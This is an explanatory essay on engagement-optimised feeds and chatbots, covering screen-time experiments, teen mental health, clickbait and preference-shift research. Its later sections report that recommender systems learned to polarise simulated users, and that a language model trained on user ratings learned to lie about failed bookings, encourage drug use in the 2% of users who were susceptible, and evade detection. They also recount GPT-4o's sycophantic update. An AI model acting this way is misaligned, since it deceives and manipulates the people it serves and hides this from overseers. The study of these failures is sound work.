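Mood is only part of what people care about, and someone may accept a little anxiety to know what their friends are doing. Another approach is to ask whether people spend the amount of time on apps that they would choose. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied this with about 2,000 American adults over roughly three months in 2020. An app on their phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

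One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them immediately. Setting limits was optional, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. They would have no reason to pay for limits if they always spent as much time on the apps as they wanted to.

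For three weeks, another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes a day less. This suggests that use is habit-forming, meaning that using an app less now makes people want it less later.

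The researchers combined the two results in a model. Limits cut use by 22 minutes a day in the short run, and use then falls further as the habit weakens. In the long run, the model estimates that people without self-control problems would spend 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. By this estimate, somebody who spends about 155 minutes a day on these apps wants to spend about 107. The figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to incentives. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they think that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

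This overuse is a real-world counterpart to the extra items that people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model watch after their considered self has had enough. Participants' predictions also support the model's assumption that people know how long their visits will last. Those without either treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. People seem to anticipate most of their overuse but still don't prevent it.

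Individuals vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, attributes less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Two people with the same screen time could belong to different groups, and a company that records only minutes couldn't tell them apart.

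Curbing overuse had only a small effect on wellbeing. The payments improved overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. The limits improved it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost Americans about $20 billion a year, whereas estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

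The evidence therefore supports the complaint that people would rather not spend roughly a third of the time that the company counts as success. It gives little support to the stronger claim, made by some critics of engagement, that people get nothing from these products.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection still applies, because the 31% figure is based on the assumption that the wishes that count are the ones people have when they set tomorrow's limit. But participants chose the limits themselves and kept them for weeks, though they could have dropped them. This is better evidence of a settled preference than a researcher's opinion about how people should spend their time. The experiment predates much of the growth of short videos, which may have changed how much of their use people would rather avoid.

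### The dispute over teenagers

The participants in that experiment were on average 34, whereas the lawsuits and new laws mostly concern children and teenagers. Researchers disagree about whether, and how much, social media has contributed to the decline in young people's mental health.

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from slightly older people. In the 2020 deactivation study, Allcott and colleagues found the largest Instagram effect among women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations after they left the app. No other group showed an effect clearly different from zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which makes a chance result more likely, but it matches a worry that critics had already raised about Instagram and young women. Between 2008 and 2022, a similar measure for Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations.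 The effect of leaving Instagram on that age group was about 17% as large. That doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because leaving an app for five weeks while everyone else still uses it may affect people quite differently from a whole generation adopting it over fifteen years.

*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also found that people who cut their social media use had fewer symptoms of depression. It describes an earlier review in which five of seven trials found a significant reduction in depression.

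*英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, describes a month-long British government study of people aged 13 to 17. The researchers assigned each participant one of three restrictions: 15 minutes a day on each platform, no access between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., or no social media apps at all. The night-time block resembles the one in Meta's settlement with the American states. The study reported improvements in wellbeing, sleep, concentration and family life. However, participants knew about their restrictions, and people who expect a change to help may report that it did.

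Sceptics can cite four more recent experiments, which Dolan (2026) reports in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* The experiments included more than 870 young adults in total. The researchers asked some participants to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and this did not improve their mental health. But the vast majority of those asked to cut back went over their limits, so the experiments show that telling people to cut back doesn't help, and are much weaker evidence about the effects of actually cutting back. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment had software that closed the app, and their use fell.

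The psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026) that the time young people spend on social media predicts almost nothing about their mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. The technology site Techdirt makes a similar case in *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), based on two studies with very large samples.

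A large sample makes a correlation more precise, but it doesn't show what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may go online more because they are unhappy, which would make social media look worse than it is, while sociable teenagers may also use it more, which would make it look better. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This weakens the correlations that sceptics rely on as much as those that critics of social media have used for years.

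The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a small average effect is consistent with the experiments on both sides. If time spent is a poor predictor of harm, as Ferguson argues, that weakens the case for using it as a metric, because a company could not use it to identify the teenagers who are struggling. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may be as important as restricting access.

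None of this shows that ranking by engagement is to blame, and some of the harm may occur without any ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that Facebook's arrival at colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed, worsened students' mental health. Comparing oneself with other people's photographs could be harmful whatever order they appear in.

Better evidence on access may come from national bans. *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026) reports that Britain plans to ban social media for under-16s and that more than 300,000 young people will take part in research on the effects. Unlike a deactivation experiment, a ban also applies to a teenager's friends, so nobody misses out by leaving alone. If mental health improves, that would be strong evidence about access to social media. It still wouldn't show whether the same app with a different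 ranking would have helped as much. Testing that requires experiments that change the ranking and leave the app in place.

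## How do users and creators adapt to what a product rewards?

An experiment that changed only the ranking could still miss some of the effects of that change if it ended after a few weeks, because users take time to learn which posts get a response and creators take time to learn which videos spread. The ranking system then learns from their changed behaviour.

### The loop between behaviour and ranking

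People can only click on what they see, so a feed's ranking affects the data that will train its next version. If a feed puts an article about a celebrity divorce at the top, more people notice it and click on it, and the system treats those clicks as evidence of interest and recommends more articles like it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data trains the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour.

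The system therefore learns partly from the effects of its own earlier choices. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured this with 585 American users of the discussion site Reddit. Participants saw screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and picked one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of being picked by about 40%, although few participants said that position had influenced them. Participants also found posts about as relevant, trustworthy and well made in lower positions as at the top. A system that treated these picks as votes would score a post higher for being at the top, even though participants didn't think it was better there. Engineers can correct for position, but only as well as they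 can estimate its effect.

Lerman calls the wider problem "functional misalignment", a mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and the human goals its predictions are meant to serve. The system works as its designers intended, but it learns from the wrong signals. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A model trained on behaviour learns mainly from these reactions, and the feedback loop amplifies them. Lerman concludes that more behavioural data and better predictions wouldn't help, and that publishing the ranking formula wouldn't protect anyone from the problem. Lerman proposes limiting the feedback itself.

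The paper presents a theoretical framework and reports no new experiment. Its conclusion about data is also too strong, because whether people come back is behavioural data too, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model it gives information about welfare that session length does not. Lerman's claim that the loop contributes to polarisation and mental illness is harder to establish than the loop itself.

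### Eight versions of one music market

A real platform has only one history, so nobody can check whether its hits would have succeeded anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this in their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by creating several histories. Their website, MusicLab, let 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

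One group saw only band and song names. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these people into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few popular songs than in the group without counts. A song could also do well in one world and badly in another.

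The researchers ran the experiment first with the songs in random order, then with the most downloaded songs at the top, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were greater in the second version. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

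MusicLab weakens the argument that ranking by behaviour merely defers to users. Everyone chose freely and the same rule applied in each world, yet different songs became popular in different worlds. People's choices limited which songs could succeed, but within those limits, early chance events did much to determine which ones did.

A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, inverted the popularity shown for each song, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. The false popularity of most songs became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

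Visible counts don't always have this effect. Chan and colleagues found that hiding vote and comment counts did not significantly change which posts people picked. All the posts had already reached Reddit's popular feed, so participants may have learned little from the counts, whereas MusicLab's participants had never heard of the bands.

### What likes teach people to post

People also learn from likes and shares how others have received their posts. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. An animal free to press a lever at any time presses more often when presses bring more food, because it misses out on more food by waiting. If people respond to likes in the same way, they should leave shorter gaps between posts when their posts have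 been getting more likes.

The researchers analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. On Instagram, the gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's recent rate of reward was high. On the forums, the gaps were between 8% and 18% shorter. A model in which people learn from likes described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posts at a steady average rate.

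Popular users might post more for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 176 people 25 minutes to post humorous images as often as they wanted, and controlled how many likes each post seemed to receive. Gaps between posts were about 11% longer when posts received 0 to 9 likes than when they received 10 to 19. Likes therefore affect how often people post. Lindström and colleagues accept that people also have other motives for posting, such as expressing themselves or building relationships.

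Likes can also affect what people say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline that dragged a passenger off an overbooked plane. A program labelled a tweet as outraged if its writer expressed emotions such as anger or disgust at a moral violation and blamed someone or wanted them punished.

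If a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate accounts for how much the person usually tweeted and for the response to their other tweets. It does not mean that outrage keeps rising by 2% or 3% every day. The effect was small, and even smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter. Brady and colleagues suggest that experienced users may already have adjusted to what their followers reward.

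In two further experiments, each with 120 participants, people chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one on an imitation of Twitter. Over the course of the experiment, they learned to choose whichever kind earned more likes, whether it was outraged or neutral. The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about it in ordinary life. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, adds that the neural link between outrage and reward is still hypothetical.

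The ranking objective affects this process by determining how many people see a post and can therefore like it. If a feed promotes outraged tweets because they attract replies, the people who write them also get more likes. But none of these experiments changed a ranking algorithm. Some of the effect comes simply from displaying the like count, since people using a chronological feed with a like button would also learn what their followers enjoy.

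### Why good creators use clickbait

People who make videos or articles for an audience can respond to a metric by improving their work or by using tricks such as misleading headlines. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who do both. Each creator makes one item, and the platform recommends the item with the highest engagement that the user would still be willing to consume. In the simplest version:

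user's gain = α + quality − tricks/t

engagement = quality + tricks

Here α is the benefit a user gets from an item made with no effort, and t is the user's tolerance for tricks. Users reject any item that would give them a negative net benefit. Improving quality takes more effort than adding tricks.

Suppose α and t are both 1 and tricks cost nothing. If an article has a quality of 0.5 and no tricks, the reader gains 1.5 and the article scores 0.5 for engagement. An article with a quality of 0 and one unit of tricks gives the reader no gain but scores 1, so it ranks first. The writer of the first article can take the top rank by adding 1.5 units of tricks, which raises its engagement to 2 but reduces the reader's gain to zero.

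Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and tricks take some effort or money to produce, items with more tricks are at least as good in quality as items with fewer. Tricks drive users away unless the item is good enough to make up for them, so a creator can use more tricks in a better item without losing users. This helps explain why a carefully researched video may still have a ridiculous title.

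With two creators and the numbers above, the model gives these averages:

| How the platform ranks | Quality of what users see | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement encourages creators to make work as good as they would if the platform ranked by quality, but the tricks they use to raise engagement cancel the whole benefit to users. Users would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then make no effort. Ranking by quality is an ideal, because platforms often can't observe quality directly.

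Oddly, the model also implies that average quality falls when tricks take more effort, because creators then divert some of that effort from their work. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators wouldn't have to work out how to game them. But higher quality needn't help users. In the table, users gain nothing when tricks take no effort, even though quality is then at its highest.

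These results depend on users being alike. When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement does better than random recommendations in some cases and worse in others. Ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when creators each aim at a small group of users and so have little reason to invest in good work.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the model on Twitter survey data from Milli and colleagues. They treated an angry tone as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. The correlation is also poor evidence about quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

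Evidence from real creators supports the model's premise that rewards affect what people make. Chan and colleagues cite research by Gurjar and colleagues, who found that users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their posts more like the ones that first brought them attention. The publishers and political parties that complained about Facebook's 2018 formula described a similar pressure. Neither case shows whether audiences ended up worse off, which is the model's more important conclusion.

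### When a score replaces a goal

A creator may seek views only for the income, and would stop if the income no longer depended on them. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) examines people who come to care about the number itself. One example is a relative's holiday with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step goal. Nguyen doubts that they had ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

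Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when people whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, are presented with a simplified version of those values by their surroundings. The simplified version, often a number, comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. Value capture can be voluntary, since many people buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation. Nguyen objects that institutions design metrics to be easy to measure and compare on a large scale, so people who adopt them give up adapting their values to their own lives.

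Value capture differs from using a number as a guide and from responding to an incentive. Someone who uses a step count as a guide may keep it for three months, ask whether they feel healthier, and give it up if they don't. Law schools responded to an incentive when *US News & World Report* began ranking them in America. Many abandoned distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Their administrators may have kept their old values and had no choice. But Nguyen thinks many applicants were captured. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and found that most seemed to care about the rankings directly, and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list.

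Evidence for value capture would therefore need to show people following a score against their own stated aims, with no outside reward for doing so, and without reconsidering when the score stops serving those aims. Lindström and colleagues' results don't show this, because someone who posts more after getting likes may reasonably take them as a sign that friends enjoy the posts. Law school applicants' behaviour is better evidence, but employers also care about the schools' rankings, which gives applicants a practical reason to follow them.

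Nguyen also cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments became very keen to improve their rank, although doing so brought no concrete reward and the index's designers had warned that it was a gross simplification. Even this case isn't conclusive, because a government may still want the prestige.

Asking people about their values may not reveal whether a metric has captured them, because Nguyen thinks that people can be captured without noticing. An academic may sincerely say that she values understanding but judge each of her articles by its citation count. Observing people's choices would be a better test. Researchers could ask people what they hope to get from posting, hide like counts from a random half of them for some months, and then have everyone choose between a post for close friends and one likely to please more strangers.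 If the people who had seen the counts chose the post for strangers more often, against their own stated aims and with nothing to gain, that would be good evidence of capture. Ohio State University's *Values and Motivation* describes related research on graduate students, schoolteachers and undergraduates, which examines when a narrow focus on indicators harms the goals those indicators are meant to serve.

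Nguyen's account covers groups as well as individuals. Most users never see a company's retention figures, so those figures can't capture their values, but the company's staff see the figures every day. A product team that sincerely wants satisfied users but bases every launch decision on time spent would fit his account.

### How much do users drive the outcome?

There is also good evidence that users are less easily led than this suggests. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, combined surveys with browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of these channels. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely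 saw recommendations for such videos.

These findings count against the claim that YouTube's algorithm routinely leads ordinary viewers to extremism. But the data come from after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend fewer such videos, so they don't cover the earlier system. Subscribing also prompts further recommendations, so a viewer's own demand can start the loop. Brady and colleagues raise a similar possibility about Twitter, where people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage. Those networks may encourage outrage, but outraged people may also choose to follow extreme accounts, and the researchers think it very likely that both happen.

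Some users also try to control what the system learns about them. They may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* cites research by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as evidence of this strategic behaviour. If users could easily steer their feeds this way, a defender of optimising for engagement could argue that people who dislike their feeds are responsible for them.

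*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models how hard it is for users to steer recommendations. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The person decides deliberately whether to accept a recommendation, but impulse then determines how long they listen. Suppose calm music keeps them listening for 5 songs and the singer for 20. A system that maximises listening will favour calm music only if the person accepts the singer's music less than a quarter (5/20) of the time. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

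If most other users prefer the singer, so that the system recommends the singer by default, refusing is worthwhile only for a listener who looks far enough ahead:

number of recommendations ahead > b/(b − a)

Here b is the value to the listener of accepting calm music, and a is the value of accepting the singer. If b is 10 and a is 5, the listener has to look more than 2 recommendations ahead. That rises to more than 5 if a is 8, and more than 20 if a is 9.5. Steering therefore takes more patience the closer the two values are. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time, so the system never receives evidence that this person wanted calm music.

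A button for showing disinterest can help, provided that pressing it takes a little effort, because the user can then send a signal without refusing so much music. When a is 8, a button that takes 0.5 units of effort to press reduces the required foresight from 5 recommendations to 4.25. If calm music held the listener for 16 songs instead of 5, the same button would reduce it to about 2. The button therefore helps least when the tempting option holds people much longer than the better one, which is also when recommending the tempting option would increase engagement most.

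In the model, users know how much they will value each option, and the system correctly infers their strategies. Real users often have to guess what a skipped song or a pressed button will do, which probably makes steering harder. The burden is also uneven, even though the company applies the same rule to everyone. A listener who wants the singer gets the right music without doing anything, while one who wants calm has to give up some enjoyment to get it.

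## Can an optimised system learn to change what users want?

The listener who wanted calm music had fixed tastes and had to teach them to the system. But someone who is recommended the same singer every day may come to love that singer, in which case the recommendations have changed the tastes they were responding to. This is a preference shift, a change that a system causes in what its users want. Friends, teachers and advertisers also change what people want, but researchers worry about optimised systems because shifting preferences can raise the metric, so a system may learn to do it even if nobody at the company intends it.

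### Why looking ahead matters

Suppose a news app has two kinds of reader. Generalists click on 50% of varied articles but only 20% of angry political ones. Devotees click on 80% of angry political articles. Suppose five angry political articles in a row permanently turn a generalist into a devotee. The app can show a new generalist either only varied articles or only angry political ones.

| Articles shown | Expected clicks, varied articles | Expected clicks, political articles |
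|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 50 | 77 |

A system that maximises the next click will show the generalist varied articles, because the generalist initially clicks on 50% of those and 20% of political ones. A system that maximises clicks over 100 articles will show political ones, because it loses 1.5 clicks on the first five articles and then gains 0.3 on every one after that. To learn this, it needs only data in which readers who saw a run of political articles clicked more afterwards, not a concept of a preference. Engineers can train software to plan this way with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which sequences earn the most total reward.

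Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for a person who can change once and can't change back. If in the long run the system can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

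A "myopic" system, which maximises only the next click, has no incentive to change what users want, because the benefit of changing them comes later. It can still change them by accident. If a reader already clicks on politics slightly more than on other topics, the system will show them more of it, and their interest may grow.

A system with a short horizon also has an incentive to recommend clickbait, because it counts the next click but not the trust people later lose in its recommendations. Longer horizons can solve this problem, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring them. However, they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

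### Three simulations

Researchers first studied these incentives in simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether making a system myopic reliably stops it from pursuing long-run gains. In one test, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more in that round but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers rewarded the programs only for the current round and expected them to defect. Under ordinary training, the programs did.

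The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate. Each was still learning only from immediate rewards, but programs that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to score higher when the researchers compared them, so the selection step favoured them.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more likely to return if they liked the top article. The simulation therefore made some change inevitable, but recommenders trained with the selection step changed users' interests more and drove out some types of user faster. They also learned to predict clicks faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers tried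 to prevent selection from increasing these changes by moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Companies also select between versions of a system when they run A/B tests. Engineers may train a ranking model to predict only the next click, but if they keep whichever version brings the most people back over several weeks, they will favour any version that happens to make its users easier to retain.

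Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that planned ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more partisan, as some studies of social media have found.

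The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, though they rarely clicked on those, and switched in the second half to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists mostly got centrist articles, because in this simulation the system couldn't polarise them.

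Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They test for it by asking whether the system would have made different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on what people want. The system's score was accurate, since the simulated users did click. A simple rule that picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then kept recommending the most successful one got about as many clicks without using polarisation as a strategy. But the planning system learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it.

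In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such shifts before a company launches a recommender. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to forecast how those users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They also scored the items users chose against what the users had wanted at the start and against what they would have come to want if the recommendations had been random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

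| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items they would have got nothing out of at the start. The penalty fixed this but lowered engagement by about 30%. The penalised system did well in the last two columns because the researchers trained it to raise those numbers. The more useful result is that their forecasts ranked the systems correctly even when the forecasting model had to learn from records how preferences change.

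The penalty also discourages harmless changes, as Carroll and colleagues (2022) acknowledge. For example, someone who discovers jazz through a good recommendation has moved away from both standards.

### Do real recommenders meet these assumptions?

The simulations assume that the system plans ahead or is selected for its long-run results. The ranking formulas that Facebook and Twitter have described mostly predict what a person will do with each post, which doesn't require planning ahead. But Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Nearly all large platforms also use A/B tests to select between versions of their systems.

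The simulations also assume that recommendations can change people's preferences substantially and in ways that raise engagement. Evidence for this from real platforms is weaker. The experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on affective polarisation, and most viewing of extremist YouTube channels came from people who already held resentful views. Neither finding rules out slower changes or changes in non-political tastes.

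All three sets of researchers designed their simulated users so that a system could score better by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their simulation is far simpler than an industrial system, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence happens in practice. The simulations are good evidence that the incentive exists and that ordinary learning methods can find it, but not that any platform has learned to change its users in this way.

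### Which preferences should judge the system?

Even a perfect measurement of preference shifts wouldn't show which of them are bad, because a person may object to a shift beforehand and approve of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a man called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now score a conspiracy video at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would score each one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each video, showing him conspiracy videos is worthwhile from the third one on.

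The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and finds a fault in each.

| What the system should satisfy | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system gains even more from changing people |
| The person's initial preferences | People may stay stuck with views they would have outgrown |
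| The preferences the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
| Preferences at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's immediate reaction to the next action only | Clickbait still wins, and the system can't plan ahead for the person's benefit |
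| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as no system | Often only doing nothing passes |

Sticking to users' initial preferences can go wrong, even though it seems to give the system no reason to change anyone. The paper gives two examples. Charlie still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot, and the chatbot encourages them because that is what he wanted at the start. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life and keep him there, even though he hates it once he has it.

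Requiring every possible version of the person to accept the system avoids both problems, but it is very restrictive. In Bob's case it rules out everything except leaving him alone. That seems right for conspiracy videos, but the same numbers could describe a pupil who hates learning the violin at first and later loves it, and the rule would then stop a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that we may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate.

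They doubt there is one correct answer, but they don't think the problem is hopeless. When the wishes of friends or children change, people still manage to help them, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose wishes count.

According to the deference argument for engagement, a company should give people what they want. If the feed affects what Bob wants, the company can't use that principle to decide whether to defer to his preferences from before or after he watched the videos. A company that trains a recommender on clicks already defers to his preferences at the time of each click, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. It therefore judges the system's influence by preferences the system has helped to create. This conflict is harder to settle than the one between an impulsive and a considered self, because Bob may endorse his new views after careful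 reflection.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Chat assistants can influence people more directly than feeds can, because they write their own replies. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly. Paid annotators have traditionally supplied many of these ratings. Users also rate answers for free by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

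*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on what happens when a developer trains a model on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

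When all the users gave ratings that the model could exploit, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- Users who wanted support for violence, theft or drug use got encouragement, because they rated it highly.
- Users who asked political questions got strong agreement, however extreme their views.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to tell them it had worked, or to put them off with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.
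- Users who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, heard less about the drawbacks and did it more often.

In the first two cases, the model exploited wishes and opinions that people already had. In the booking case, it either exploited users' ignorance or tried to change their minds about the trip. In the last case, it made people more likely to do something harmful that they had been unsure about. However, the researchers assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and then rate the conversation more highly, an assumption they admit is unrealistic.

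Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy test again with only 2% of users responding well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions implied neither.

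This is a problem for any company that relies on averages. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language were no worse than before training. An A/B test might even favour such a model, since the susceptible 2% of users would give it more thumbs-ups and nobody else would notice a difference.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking test, this stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

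The experiment had no real users, and its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The results show that a model can learn to exploit a few people's weaknesses even with a very short horizon, but they don't show a chatbot reshaping someone's preferences over months.

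### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

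OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves, much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a feed. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that such ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

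The update's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers relied on the metrics over the expert testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

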